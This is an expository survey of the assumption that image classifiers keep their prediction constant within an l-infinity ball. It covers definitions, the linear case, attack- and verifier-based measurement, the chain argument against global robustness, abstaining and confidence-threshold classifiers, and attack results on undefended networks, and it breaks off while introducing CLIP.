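# Delta-robust classifiers: the assumption that predictions stay constant within an ℓ∞ ball, and whether neural networks satisfy it

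## What it means for a prediction to be constant in an ℓ∞ ball

A classifier is a function that gives every input one label from a fixed list. An image classifier takes the brightness values of an image's pixels and returns "cat", "ship" or some other class. The classifier is δ-robust at an input if the label stays the same whenever every coordinate of that input changes by at most δ. For an image, no change of up to δ per pixel alters the label, even if someone chooses the change for that purpose.

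Most classifiers studied today are neural networks, which often lack this property. *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* (Gourdeau, 2023) reproduces a well-known example that Christian Szegedy and colleagues published in 2013, in which a network labels a picture of a school bus an ostrich after a small change to the pixels. Szegedy's group coined the term "adversarial example" for such inputs. Much research since then has measured the problem or tried to train networks that resist it. Other methods assume, in some form, that predictions are constant within a ball. They include methods for verifying networks, estimating how often they fail, explaining single predictions and bounding the damage done by privacy noise. Their usefulness for a given network depends on how often that network satisfies the assumption.

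### Definitions

An input is a list of d numbers, x = (x₁, …, x_d), and the classifier f maps each input to one of K labels. A neural network usually computes K scores and returns the label with the highest score. The ℓ∞ norm of a vector is the largest absolute value among its entries, ‖v‖∞ = max |vᵢ|, and the ℓ∞ ball of radius δ around x contains every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ δ. This ball is a d-dimensional cube with sides of length 2δ, because each coordinate can change by up to δ independently of the others. If pixel values run from 0 to 1 in 255 steps, a radius of 4/255 lets every pixel change by up to four grey levels at once.

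The classifier f is δ-robust at x if f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ in that ball. *Quantifying Classifier Utility under Local Differential Privacy* (2025) builds a guarantee on exactly this property, and *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) gives the same definition as the thing a verification program has to prove. (The letter for the radius varies: θ, ε and ρ are all in use.)

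The robust radius at x is the largest radius up to which the prediction stays constant. *Towards Certifying L-infinity Robustness using Neural Networks with L-inf-dist Neurons* (2021) cites a proof that computing it exactly is NP-hard for networks built from ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. In practice, people therefore compute a certified radius instead, a proved lower bound on the robust radius.

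The definition above applies to a single input. For a distribution of inputs, such as the images a camera will see, one can measure the violation rate, which is the share of inputs at which f is not δ-robust. This rate is hard to interpret without knowing the distribution and δ, and for a fixed classifier it never falls as δ grows. The strictest version, global δ-robustness, requires the prediction to be constant in the ball around every point of the input space. *Robustness of Neural Networks* (2019) describes this as too strong to be of practical use because most real networks are likely to violate it. In fact, almost no useful classifier can satisfy it. *Verification of Neural Networks Local Differential Classification Privacy* (2023) notes that proving robustness for every valid input would be ideal, but that researchers have widely studied robustness at given inputs instead.

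The assumption is useful to theorists because if a classifier f is constant in the ball around x, running it once on x determines its label at all of the infinitely many points in that cube. A finite number of runs can then determine the labels in a region that finitely many cubes cover. *On the Hardness of Robust Classification* (Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues, 2019) notes that evaluating a robust loss on real-valued inputs in principle requires going through a continuum of points. Extra structure can make the task finite, such as a large margin between classes or a Lipschitz condition, which limits how fast a function's output can change. Constancy in a ball is about the simplest structure of this kind. The theorems usually need the network's label to be constant. The intuition that makes the assumption sound plausible, that a small change to a picture of a dog normally leaves a picture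 of a dog, is about the true label.

### The linear case

For a linear classifier one can work everything out by hand. Let the score be s(x) = w·x + b, with one label for positive scores and the other for negative ones, and suppose s(x) is positive. Adding a perturbation v changes the score by w·v = Σ wᵢvᵢ. If no entry of v exceeds δ in size, each term of the sum is at least −δ|wᵢ|, and it reaches that value when vᵢ has size δ and the opposite sign to wᵢ. The coordinates do not constrain one another, so an adversary can reach the minimum in all of them together. The worst perturbation therefore lowers the score by

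δ(|w₁| + … + |w_d|) = δ‖w‖₁,

and the label survives as long as s(x) is larger than this. The robust radius is |s(x)| / ‖w‖₁. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, derives the same formula for other norms as well: whichever norm measures the perturbation, its dual norm measures the weights, and the dual of ℓ∞ is ℓ₁.

Suppose a linear classifier has 10,000 weights, each equal to +0.01 or −0.01, and gives an input a score of 0.5. Then ‖w‖₁ = 100 and the robust radius is 0.5/100 = 0.005. On pixels with 255 steps, that is about 1.3 grey levels, which is too small to see. Changing one pixel by this amount barely affects the score, but changing all 10,000 in the harmful direction is enough to bring it to the decision boundary. With only 100 such weights and the same score, the radius would be 0.5, or half the range from black to white.

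At δ = 0.006 the classifier is not δ-robust at this input, since the worst perturbation lowers the score by 0.6. But if each pixel moves up or down by 0.006 at random, the effects mostly cancel, and the score typically shifts by about 0.006, roughly one eightieth of the shift needed to change the label. Someone who tested this classifier with random noise would almost certainly find nothing wrong. Such a test addresses a weaker property called probabilistic robustness, which requires the prediction to stay constant for all but a stated small share of random points in the ball. The classifier satisfies this property here by a very wide margin.

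The formula for the radius does not apply to neural networks, because they are not linear. Near x, though, the same direction of attack approximately works, with the gradient of the network's loss in place of w. The fast gradient sign method, the oldest of the standard attacks, moves every coordinate by δ according to the sign of that gradient.

### A constant label and a correct label

A classifier that returns "cat" for every input is δ-robust everywhere, for every δ. In *A general framework for defining and optimizing robustness*, Tibo, Jaeger and Larsen (2020) postulate that robustness and accuracy are separate properties and that a constant classifier is as robust as possible. *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors* (2024) points out that the accuracy of such a classifier can be as low as 1/K, where K is the number of classes.

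Papers differ in which of the two they use. In *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018) sorted the definitions by what they compare the new prediction f(x′) with. Some papers compare it with the old prediction f(x), some with the true label c(x) of the original input, and some with the true label c(x′) of the perturbed input. δ-robustness compares f(x′) with f(x), so it doesn't depend on the true label. All three definitions agree if f is right at x and the true label is also constant in the ball, but either condition can fail.

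Gourdeau and colleagues turned the two comparisons with a true label into measures of risk:

- The constant-in-the-ball risk is the probability that the ball around a random x contains some z with f(z) ≠ c(x).
- The exact-in-the-ball risk is the probability that it contains some z with f(z) ≠ c(z).

To evaluate the constant-in-the-ball risk at a test input, one needs the classifier and the input's label, which the dataset supplies. Evaluating the exact-in-the-ball risk also requires the true labels of the other points in the ball, which nobody has labelled. This is probably the main reason experimental work uses the constant-in-the-ball risk.

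Even a perfect classifier can have a high constant-in-the-ball risk. Gourdeau gives an example on strings of bits, where the ball contains the strings that differ from x in at most one bit. (On bits, an ℓ∞ ball would hold either the string alone or every string, so counting flipped bits is the sensible distance.) Let the true label be 1 exactly when the first k bits are all 1, and draw strings uniformly. With k = 3, the true rule has a risk of 4/8, because one string in eight has label 1, which a single flip can change, and three in eight have label 0 but are one flip away from label 1. The rule that always answers 0 ignores the input but has a risk of only 1/8, so minimising this risk would favour it over the true rule.

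In that example the true label changes inside the ball, so a classifier that stays constant there makes a mistake. This also happens with images if δ is large enough. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) studied a network for handwritten digits that was proven, for 87% of test images, to return the image's correct original label throughout the ℓ∞ ball of radius 0.4. One of the researchers edited 50 test images by hand, within that radius, until they looked like other digits. For 88% of the edited images, at least 70% of the human judges agreed on a new label. The network matched the human labels on 12% of the 50. The proof was sound, but it guaranteed that the network would keep the original label, which is wrong when the edit changes the true label.

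A radius of 0.4 is huge, about 100 grey levels, and digits are unusually easy to redraw. It would be wrong to conclude that constancy is generally a mistake at the radii common for photographs. The problem does not vanish there either. Tramèr and colleagues cite a perturbation of 16/255 that gives a picture of a cat the look of a shower-curtain print, which is also a class in ImageNet, the large collection of labelled photographs. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) tested people on the attacked images that its best network got wrong on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs, and people failed on many of them too. (That people fail to recognise an image does not show that it now belongs to another class, only that the original label is no longer obviously right.)

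One response is to let the radius vary. *On the (Un-)Avoidability of Adversarial Examples* (2021) requires a classifier to be constant in a ball only where an ideal classifier is. This is the right target, but it depends on knowing the ideal classifier. Theoretical papers more often assume that the problem does not arise. For example, Awasthi, Dutta and Vijayaraghavan (2019) state in *On Robustness to Adversarial Examples and Polynomial Optimization* that their learning guarantees assume a true labelling that is constant within δ of every example the distribution can produce.

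### Measuring violations

Since nobody can compute robust radii exactly for large networks, measurement works from two sides.

An attack is a program that searches the ball for a point that the network labels differently from x. The usual attack is projected gradient descent. It starts at x, moves every coordinate by a fixed step in the direction that raises the network's loss, pulls the result back into the ball if it has left, and repeats, sometimes more than a thousand times. If it finds a point with a different label, running the network on that point proves that the prediction is not constant in the ball. The share of inputs on which an attack succeeds is therefore a lower bound on the violation rate.

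A failed attack does not prove that the prediction is constant in the ball, because the search visits only a handful of points and a stronger attack may still succeed. In *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent*, Doldo, Everett and colleagues (2025) found that unsuccessful searches often return to a point they have already visited. The steps then repeat forever, so stopping the search early does not change its result.

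A verifier instead tries to prove that no point in the ball gets a different label, typically by bounding the network's scores over the whole ball at once. If the verifier is sound, the share of inputs with a proof is a lower bound on the share at which f is δ-robust, and the share without a proof is an upper bound on the violation rate. An input without a proof may still be robust. *Cascading Robustness Verification* (2026) stresses that a verifier with loose bounds undercounts robust inputs, so the result depends on the quality of both the verifier and the network.

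Published results usually give accuracies rather than a violation rate. Clean accuracy is the share of unperturbed test inputs that the network classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share that it classifies correctly and for which a stated attack finds no adversarial example. Certified accuracy is the share for which a proof shows that the correct label holds throughout the ball. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) reports all three and notes that accuracy under attack cannot fall below certified accuracy. The true robust accuracy, which is the share of test inputs classified correctly throughout the ball, lies between those two values.

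To get from these figures to violations, one has to take out the clean mistakes. Robust accuracy counts an input as a failure if the network had it wrong from the start, even if the wrong label is perfectly constant. Among correctly classified inputs, the violation rate that the attack demonstrates is

1 − (robust accuracy / clean accuracy).

Suppose a network has a clean accuracy of 90%, a robust accuracy of 60% and a certified accuracy of 45%. The attack has found violations at 1 − 60/90, or 33%, of the correctly classified inputs. The rate is not 40% because that figure includes the 10% of inputs that the network misclassifies without an attack. Certified accuracy gives an upper bound of 1 − 45/90, or 50%, so the true violation rate among correctly classified inputs is between 33% and 50%.

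The range is wider for all inputs together, because the usual figures don't measure whether predictions stay constant around the 10% of inputs that the network gets wrong. Awasthi and colleagues note that a perturbation may turn a wrong prediction into a right one. That violates δ-robustness, though few people would call the result an adversarial example. In the example, the violation rate over all inputs is at least 90 − 60 = 30% and at most 100 − 45 = 55%.

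### What a conditional guarantee is worth

The theorems that rely on constancy have the form "if f is δ-robust at x, then C holds at x", where C might be that noise of size up to δ does not change the prediction, or that a certain set of pixels is enough to fix the label. If f is not δ-robust at some x, the theorem still stands but implies nothing about that x, and C may well hold there for other reasons. In the linear example, f is not δ-robust at δ = 0.006, yet random noise of that size almost never changes the label.

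A guarantee can therefore survive a certain number of violations. Suppose the premise fails on a share β of inputs. Suppose also that on a share of at most α the premise holds and the conclusion fails anyway, which can happen if the theorem promises its conclusion only with high probability. Every input at which the conclusion fails falls under β or under α. The conclusion therefore holds on a share of at least

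1 − α − β.

The argument does not assume independence or require any knowledge of the network. With α = 1% and β = 5%, the conclusion holds for at least 94% of inputs. If β is 99% instead, the bound is zero and the theorem guarantees nothing.

Tibo and colleagues prove a bound of the same kind, which they call trivial but noteworthy. For example, if a classifier has 95% accuracy and a random perturbation of its inputs changes the true label 2% of the time and the prediction 5% of the time, its accuracy on the perturbed inputs is at least 95 − 2 − 5 = 88%. This is because a perturbed input can be misclassified only if the original was misclassified or the perturbation changed the true label or the prediction.

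The bound is valid only if β is at least as large as the true violation rate, so β has to come from a verifier. An attack may give a value that is too small. With α = 1%, the attack's 33% would suggest that the conclusion holds on at least 66% of the correctly classified inputs of the network above, but the verifier's result supports only 49%.

The bound also fails if an adversary chooses the inputs. β is the share of inputs that violate the premise under some distribution, and an adversary with a free choice will pick those inputs, where the theorem implies nothing. Limiting the adversary to small changes does not necessarily prevent this. For example, if a classifier on the number line switches labels at 0 and δ = 0.1, it is δ-robust at 0.15. An adversary can move that input by 0.1 to 0.05, which has the same label but is too close to 0 for the classifier to be δ-robust there. The theorem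 then does not apply to the input as received, even though the classifier was δ-robust at the original. Zhao makes the related point that robust risk is still an average over clean examples, so a low value means stability around typical data and not throughout the input space. To rely on the theorem against such an adversary, one would have to verify δ-robustness at each input as it arrives, or have a classifier that is δ-robust everywhere.

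## Requiring constancy at every possible input

On continuous inputs, a globally δ-robust classifier gives every input the same label. The proof is short, and each of the two usual fixes invalidates one step of it.

### The chain argument

Let the inputs be the points of [0,1]^d, and suppose f is δ-robust at every one of them. Take any two inputs x and y, let n = ⌈1/δ⌉ (1/δ rounded up), and go from x to y in n equal steps:

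z_k = x + (k/n)(y − x), for k = 0, 1, …, n.

All these points lie in [0,1]^d. Since xᵢ and yᵢ differ by at most 1, each step changes each coordinate by at most 1/n, which is at most δ. Each point is therefore in the ball around the previous one and has the same label, so f(x) = f(z₁) = … = f(y). Since x and y could be any inputs, f gives every input the same label.

With δ = 8/255, a common radius in work on colour photographs, n is 32. Any image can be turned into any other in 32 steps, and by assumption no step may change the label. Higher resolution (a larger d) doesn't increase the number of steps, because all pixels move at once.

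The argument can be reversed to find violations. Suppose a network labels x "cat" and y "ship". We can run it on the image halfway between them, keep a half whose ends have different labels, and repeat. After five halvings the ends are at most 1/32 apart, which is just under 8/255, so the network is not δ-robust at either end for δ = 8/255. Five runs are enough for any network, regardless of its training. More halvings give violations at smaller radii, so choosing a smaller δ does not make the network δ-robust everywhere.

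The proof implies nothing about how common violations are. The images on the chain are cross-fades between a cat and a ship, and a camera would hardly ever record such images.

### Images with 256 grey levels

Stored images usually have 8 bits per colour channel, so every pixel value is a multiple of 1/255. Two different images therefore differ by at least 1/255 in some pixel. If δ is below 1/255, the ball around an image contains no other image, so every classifier is trivially globally δ-robust, even one that assigns each image an arbitrary label.

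When δ is at least 1/255, the chain argument works again. Let m be the number of whole grey levels in δ. Each step moves every pixel m levels towards its target, or the remaining distance if that is smaller, so ⌈255/m⌉ steps are enough to turn any image into any other. That is 255 steps when m is 1 and 32 when m is 8. No radius makes the property rule out some classifiers while still allowing a useful one.

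Izza and Marques-Silva (2023), in *The Pros and Cons of Adversarial Robustness*, make the same observation about any feature that takes values in fixed steps. They tested it on 13 binarized networks, which have very coarse internal values, at radii just above one step. A solver found a violation in each network within 34 seconds.

### The criticism by Izza and Marques-Silva

Izza and Marques-Silva also prove the real-valued case, with a slightly different argument. The line between two inputs with different labels contains a point where the label switches, and the classifier is not robust at that point for any positive radius. They then use this result to criticize much of the field.

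Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) define a classifier as certifiably robust if, for any input, one can easily guarantee a constant prediction within some set around it. Izza and Marques-Silva criticize this definition, taking the set to be a ball of one fixed radius, in which case only a constant classifier qualifies. But the wording also allows a radius that shrinks as the input approaches a decision boundary. Read that way, the definition fails only at points on the boundary, which is a much smaller problem.

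Their other main target is testing robustness at sampled inputs, as in VNN-COMP, an annual competition for verifiers. They conclude that any result there showing a network to be robust is "necessarily incorrect", which goes too far. In their own example, a classifier with a single feature switches labels at about 0.6946, so its label is constant within a radius of about 0.0054 around the training point 0.7. They are right that one can't infer from this that the classifier is robust everywhere. But a proof that the label is constant within that radius would still be correct, and verifiers produce proofs of this kind, about single inputs.

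The criticism became milder over time. The 2023 version called efforts to deliver local robustness "misguided" and robustness certification necessarily futile. In the version that Izza and Marques-Silva published in 2025, certification "can be ineffective". That version also reports an experiment in which Marabou, a verifier, searched for two inputs with different labels within a given ℓ∞ distance of each other. It found such pairs for three of five networks at radii down to 0.001, in under a minute each, but ran out of time on two convolutional networks at a radius of 0.1. The experiment adds little to the theorem, because the two unfinished cases could have been settled by halving the line segment between any two differently labelled images four times, each time keeping a half whose endpoints have different labels.

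They suspect there is no simple alternative. They recommend using robustness tools as a component in computing formal explanations of predictions, and suggest that future work might add explicit constraints that rule out impossible inputs.

### The reply from the data distribution

The obvious reply is that practitioners never meant every point of the input space. They mean photographs or sensor readings, and they want a low violation rate on those. Izza and Marques-Silva anticipate this and raise several objections:

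- One has to infer the distribution from a negligible fraction of the input space.
- A distribution makes strange inputs unlikely but does not exclude them, and the inputs may drift after deployment.
- A verifier considers every point in the ball, likely or not, so it is inconsistent to consult the distribution only when choosing the centre.

The charge of inconsistency seems wrong, because the original image comes from the world but an adversary chooses the change, and the adversary need not produce a likely image. A random sample is enough to estimate the violation rate, without a model of the distribution. If a verifier proves δ-robustness at each of 10,000 randomly drawn inputs, the violation rate is below about 0.03% with 95% confidence. Rare strange inputs don't refute that claim, because it allows for some violations.

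Drift is a problem, though, because the sample gives no information about inputs from another source or from an adversary who can submit anything. The reply works for people who name their distribution and report a rate, but not for those who call a network "certified robust" without saying for which inputs.

*Certifying Global Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2024) tries to make the distribution explicit by replacing it with a program that generates inputs. The method draws inputs from this generator, perturbs each one at random within the ball, and estimates how likely a perturbation is to cause a failure. It then fits a linear model that relates this risk to the network's margins and sums the predicted risks over the sample. Because the perturbations are random, the result concerns probabilistic robustness, and it applies to real inputs only as far as the generated ones resemble them.

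### Classifiers that may abstain

The chain argument works only if every image on the chain has an ordinary label. *Globally-Robust Neural Networks* (Leino, Wang and Fredrikson, 2021) drops this requirement by adding an extra output, ⊥, which means that the classifier declines to answer. The paper calls a classifier globally robust at radius δ if, for any two inputs within δ of each other, it gives both the same label or gives at least one of them ⊥. Such a classifier can label one end of a chain cat and the other end ship, but it must give ⊥ to at least one image in between.

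Their construction uses Lipschitz constants. Let Kᵢ be a number such that the score of class i never changes by more than Kᵢ times the distance between two inputs. If the network's top class at x is j, with score yⱼ, the score for abstaining is

y_⊥ = max over i ≠ j of { yᵢ + (Kᵢ + Kⱼ)δ }.

y_⊥ is the highest score another class could reach, relative to class j, if that class's score rose and j's fell as fast as the constants allow. The network predicts j only if yⱼ exceeds y_⊥, and otherwise abstains. Suppose the top two scores are 5 and 3 and both constants are 4. At δ = 0.2, y_⊥ is 3 + 8 × 0.2 = 4.6, so the network predicts j. At δ = 0.3, y_⊥ is 5.4, so the network abstains.

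Whenever it answers, the underlying network is δ-robust at x. To be globally robust at radius δ, it only has to run this check at radius δ/2. If two inputs within δ of each other both get answers, the point halfway between them lies in both of the smaller balls, so the two labels must be the same. (By the same reasoning, a classifier can be δ-robust at two inputs with different labels only if they are more than 2δ apart, which is why the separation between classes in real data matters.)

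During training, Leino and colleagues treat ⊥ as a label that is never correct, which penalises the network for being steeper than it needs to be. They bound the Lipschitz constants by multiplying the norms of the layers. For CIFAR-10, this bound was on the order of ten million for an ordinary network and about 16 for theirs. Once the bound is computed, checking a new input takes almost no extra computation.

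A network built this way leaves some inputs unanswered. The published results use the ℓ2 norm, the ordinary straight-line distance. On CIFAR-10, an ordinary network classified 85.7% of test images correctly. The network of Leino and colleagues classified 77.0% correctly without abstaining, but only 58.4% were both correct and certified at an ℓ2 radius of 36/255, so it would withhold about a quarter of its correct answers. Its accuracy under an attack at that radius was 69.2%, so refusals on up to 10.8% of the test images may have been unnecessary. *Relaxing Local Robustness* (2021), which extends the construction, also notes that a loose Lipschitz bound can make the network reject more points than necessary.

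The guarantee is even weaker for ℓ∞ balls. The construction is valid for any norm, but Leino and colleagues found their bound loose for ℓ∞. An ℓ2 guarantee also covers a smaller ℓ∞ ball, because the corners of an ℓ∞ ball of radius r in d dimensions are at an ℓ2 distance of r√d from the centre. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so an ℓ2 radius of 36/255 covers an ℓ∞ radius of only about 0.65/255, and a ball that small contains no other 8-bit image. The guarantee is more useful for handwritten digits, where an ℓ2 radius of 1.58 on 784 pixels covers about 14 grey levels, and the network was correct and certified on 62.8% of test images.

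Abstaining also gives up strict constancy. If ⊥ counts as a label, the chain argument applies again, and a small change near the edge of the abstaining region can turn "cat" into ⊥. An attacker can use this to stop the classifier from answering. *Certifiers Make Neural Networks Vulnerable to Availability Attacks* (2021) describes such attacks.

Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025) show in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* that earlier software implementations were unsound in ways that someone could exploit. One cause is power iteration, the usual algorithm for computing the layer norms, which approaches the true value from below. If it stops early, the constants are too small and the network may answer where it should abstain. Tobler and colleagues wrote a replacement and proved the code correct.

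### Constancy only above a confidence threshold

In the construction above, if all the constants equal K, the network answers only when its top score leads the next one by more than 2Kδ. One can also take an existing network and ask how large a lead would be enough. Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen (2024), in *Verification of Neural Networks' Global Robustness*, compute this. Their measure of confidence in a class c is the margin, the score of c minus the highest other score. For a threshold t, they require:

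if the margin of c at x is at least t, then f(x′) = c for every x′ in the ball around x.

The threshold t here is δ in the original notation. A chain of images from cat to ship can exist because some of them have margins below t, and the definition places no requirement on those images. The minimal globally robust bound is the smallest t for which the statement holds at every input, including meaningless noise.

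Solvers cannot directly check a condition on every input, so Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen look for the largest margin at which some perturbation can still push an input out of class c. The minimal bound lies just above that margin. Their tool, VHAGaR, encodes the search as a mixed-integer program, an optimisation problem in which some variables may only be 0 or 1. The mixed-integer program contains two copies of the network, one for x and one for x′, with constraints that keep the two inputs within δ of each other in every coordinate. Each ReLU unit in each copy gets a 0/1 variable that records whether it is active. The worst-case running time grows exponentially with the number of these variables, which the second copy doubles.

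To make the search feasible, VHAGaR first works out which units in one copy must be at least as large as their counterparts in the other. It also runs an attack that adjusts thousands of inputs and their perturbations together to find confident inputs whose label a perturbation can change. The best input found gives a lower bound on t. The solver then raises the lower bound and reduces the upper bound until they meet or time runs out.

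The tests covered small networks of 20 to 2,077 neurons, on MNIST (handwritten digits), Fashion-MNIST (clothing) and CIFAR-10. The table gives the reported ℓ∞ results, averaged over pairs of an original class and a wrong class. The solver had three hours. Margins are percentages of the largest margin any input can reach.

| Network | Radius | Minimal threshold | Largest margin of any dataset image |
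|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 100 neurons, trained on attacked images | 0.05 | 57–58% | 73% |
| same | 0.1 | 80–81% | 73% |
| MNIST, 550 neurons | 0.05 | 23–44% | 30% |
| same | 0.1 | 49–59% | 30% |
| MNIST, 2,077 neurons | 0.05 | 25% | 42% |
| Fashion-MNIST, 550 neurons | 0.05 | 30–59% | 46% |

At a radius of 0.1, the threshold is on average higher than the margin of the most confident image in the dataset, so the guarantee covers essentially no real images. At 0.05, some images have margins above the threshold in two of the networks, and the other two cases are undecided. The last column is a maximum, so the share of ordinary images above the threshold could be very small. Each threshold also rules out only one wrong class, so ruling out all of them requires using the largest threshold.

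Noise is probably a large part of the reason. For the 100-neuron network at 0.1, a search of 70,000 dataset images found none above 42% that a perturbation could relabel, compared with 80% over all inputs. Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen would accept a restriction to meaningful inputs in principle, but point out that there is generally no formal description of them.

The guarantee needs no assumption about where inputs come from, and checking whether it covers a new input requires only the margin. It does not cover inputs below the threshold, and a network can satisfy it merely because no input reaches the threshold. If confidence is a probability computed from the scores, as is common, dividing all scores by ten lowers every confidence without changing any label. A network might therefore pass at a threshold of 0.9 because it is never that confident. A threshold is of little use without the share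 of real inputs that exceed it.

*Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (Athavale, Teuber and colleagues, 2026) uses such probabilities and weakens the requirement further. In its symmetric version, two nearby inputs must have the same label only if the network's confidence reaches a threshold on both, so a change to a wrong label with low confidence is acceptable. This is Leino and colleagues' definition applied to a classifier that abstains below the threshold, and it makes sense if someone reviews the low-confidence cases.

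Their program, TwoSafe, bounds the difference between the two copies of the network layer by layer, and it handled networks with up to 500 ReLU units. For a network of that size that recognises human activities from 561 sensor features, it proved the stricter one-sided version at a radius of 0.001 for every threshold tested, from 0.6 up. At a radius of 0.01, it proved the one-sided version only at a threshold of 0.99, while the symmetric version held at 0.9 and failed at 0.6. The features range from −1 to 1, so the larger radius is half a percent of the range. None of the four networks tested classifies images.

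## Image classifiers trained without any defence

The chain argument does not settle whether a useful classifier could be δ-robust at every real photograph. Networks trained in the ordinary way fall far short of that. On CIFAR-10, an attack can typically change the predicted label by changing each pixel by one or two grey levels, and it succeeds on almost every image when it can change each pixel by up to eight levels (δ = 8/255).

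### Early findings

According to *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015), Szegedy's group found that barely visible changes to images could alter the decisions of networks almost as accurate as people, although the same networks tolerated random noise much better. Ian Goodfellow and colleagues then attributed this vulnerability to the nearly linear behaviour of networks and designed the fast gradient sign method.

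Fawzi and colleagues also give an example of a classifier with perfect accuracy but little robustness. Each image contains one vertical or horizontal line. Every pixel is brighter by a small amount a if the line is vertical, and darker by a if it is horizontal. A linear classifier that adds up the pixels labels every image correctly, although it ignores the direction of the line. Its ℓ∞ robust radius is a, which can be arbitrarily small without reducing accuracy on these images.

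### Estimating the robust radius with an attack

Projected gradient descent (PGD) needs a radius in advance and must be rerun for each new one. A minimum-norm attack looks for the nearest point with a different label and returns its distance from the original image. One run per image then gives the robust accuracy at every radius, because an image counts as robust at δ if this distance is larger than δ.

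Croce and Hein (2019), in *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack*, describe one such method, FAB. For an image x of class c, it works roughly as follows:

1. At the current point z, it approximates the network's scores f by linear functions. The ℓ∞ distance to the approximate boundary with another class l is |f_l(z) − f_c(z)| / ‖∇f_l(z) − ∇f_c(z)‖₁, which is the linear robust radius with a difference of gradients as the weights. FAB picks the class with the nearest boundary.
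2. It finds the point on that boundary nearest to z and the point nearest to x, keeping pixel values valid, and moves to a weighted average of the two. Including x keeps the search from drifting away from the original image.
3. If the label has changed, it records the distance from x, moves a tenth of the way back towards x and continues.
4. At the end, it searches the line between x and the best point found for the place where the label switches.

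FAB can repeat this from many random starting points and keep the smallest distance. If that distance is 0.006, the network gives a different label to a point 0.006 away from x, so the robust radius is at most 0.006. It may well be smaller, because the search can miss a nearer point. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) points out that this limitation applies even to the strongest combinations of attacks now in use.

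### How far off a single attack can be

The error can be very large. Croce and Hein attacked a CIFAR-10 network that its developers had trained with a new loss function but without attacked images. At 8/255, PGD left it with a robust accuracy of 90.2%. PGD got stuck because the network's scores were so large that the gradient of the usual loss rounded to zero. When Croce and Hein divided all the scores by a million, which doesn't change the predicted labels, the same attack reduced the accuracy to 12.9%. A larger step reduced it to 2.5%. FAB doesn't depend on the scale of the scores, and it reduced the original network's accuracy to 0.3%.

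FAB can also fail. Over 30 combinations of network and radius on MNIST and CIFAR-10, including networks with defences, its ℓ∞ result was at worst 17.1 percentage points above the best attack's.

Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024), in *AttackBench*, compared 102 implementations of 20 attacks, allowing each one 2,000 forward and backward passes per image. For each image, they used the smallest successful change found by any attack as the reference. An attack scores 100% if it matches the reference on every image, and 0% if it finds nothing within the range of distances considered. On five CIFAR-10 networks, one of them undefended, the best ℓ∞ attack scored 97.6% on average, the fast gradient sign method 62.9% and the worst attack 32%. The implementation also affects the score, as two implementations of the same attack scored 97% and 39.1% on ImageNet.

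None of the attacks reached 100%, so a combination might do better. In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) ran several minimum-norm attacks on each image and kept the smallest distance. The combination never overstates the robust radius by more than its best attack does. On 13 networks that were not used to choose the combination, it averaged 99.57% for ℓ∞, measured against the full pool of attacks.

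AutoAttack, the standard combination of four attacks, was already close, with ℓ∞ scores between 98.3% and 99.7% on the same networks. At the usual radii, it found slightly more adversarial examples than the new combination. All 30 networks in the study had some defence, so the results don't directly measure the error on undefended networks. They do suggest that robust accuracy measured with AutoAttack is fairly reliable for ℓ∞ balls, while robust accuracy measured with a single attack could be far too high.

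### Violation rates at different radii

For networks trained without a defence, Croce and Hein report an average distance of 0.006 (about 1.5 grey levels) on CIFAR-10 photographs and 0.066 (about 17 grey levels) on MNIST digits. The distance is probably larger for MNIST because most pixels in the digit images are nearly black or nearly white.

The average distance also limits how many images can have a large distance. If more than about a fifth of the CIFAR-10 images had distances above 8/255 (0.031), those images alone would push the average above 0.006. The violation rate is therefore at least about 80% at 8/255 and, by the same reasoning, at least about 60% at 4/255. This reasoning gives no lower bound at 1/255.

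Direct measurements at 8/255 are much worse than these minimums. The network with the new loss function had a clean accuracy of at least 90.2% and a robust accuracy of 0.3%, so it violated the assumption at more than 99% of the images it classified correctly. Scionis and colleagues included two CIFAR-10 networks trained only against changes to a limited number of pixels. AutoAttack reduced both to 0.0% robust accuracy at 8/255 with fewer than 200 passes per image, compared with almost 6,700 for the most resistant networks.

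The distances also vary a lot between images. Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, trained a small network for each of the 45 pairs of CIFAR-10 classes. For every correctly classified image, they computed the gradient of the loss once and looked for the smallest step in that direction that changed the label. The largest change to any pixel averaged between 0.04 and 0.18, depending on the pair, with standard deviations almost as large as the averages. Since distances can't be negative, this spread means that many images have small distances and a few have very large ones. Pairs that are hard to tell apart had the smallest average distances, such as 0.04 for birds and cats, compared with 0.17 for frogs and ships.

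These values are around ten times the 0.006 above, partly because the attack was not designed for ℓ∞ balls. A step along the gradient changes a few pixels a lot and most pixels very little. This suits Euclidean distance, but ℓ∞ distance counts only the largest change, so most pixels could change more without increasing it. In one image of an aeroplane, the step had a Euclidean length of 0.39, the absolute changes added up to 13.53, and the largest was 0.05. If the network is roughly linear over that distance, equal-sized changes of 0.39²/13.53 = 0.011, or about three grey levels, to all pixels would have the same effect. These networks also have only two classes, so an attack has only one wrong label to aim for.

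### Image-text encoders

OpenAI trained CLIP to match images with captions from the web. CLIP can classify an image by comparing it with a sentence for each class, such as "a photo of a dog", and choosing the best match. It needs no training on the dataset being classified and handles many kinds of image, so its predictions might also be more stable.

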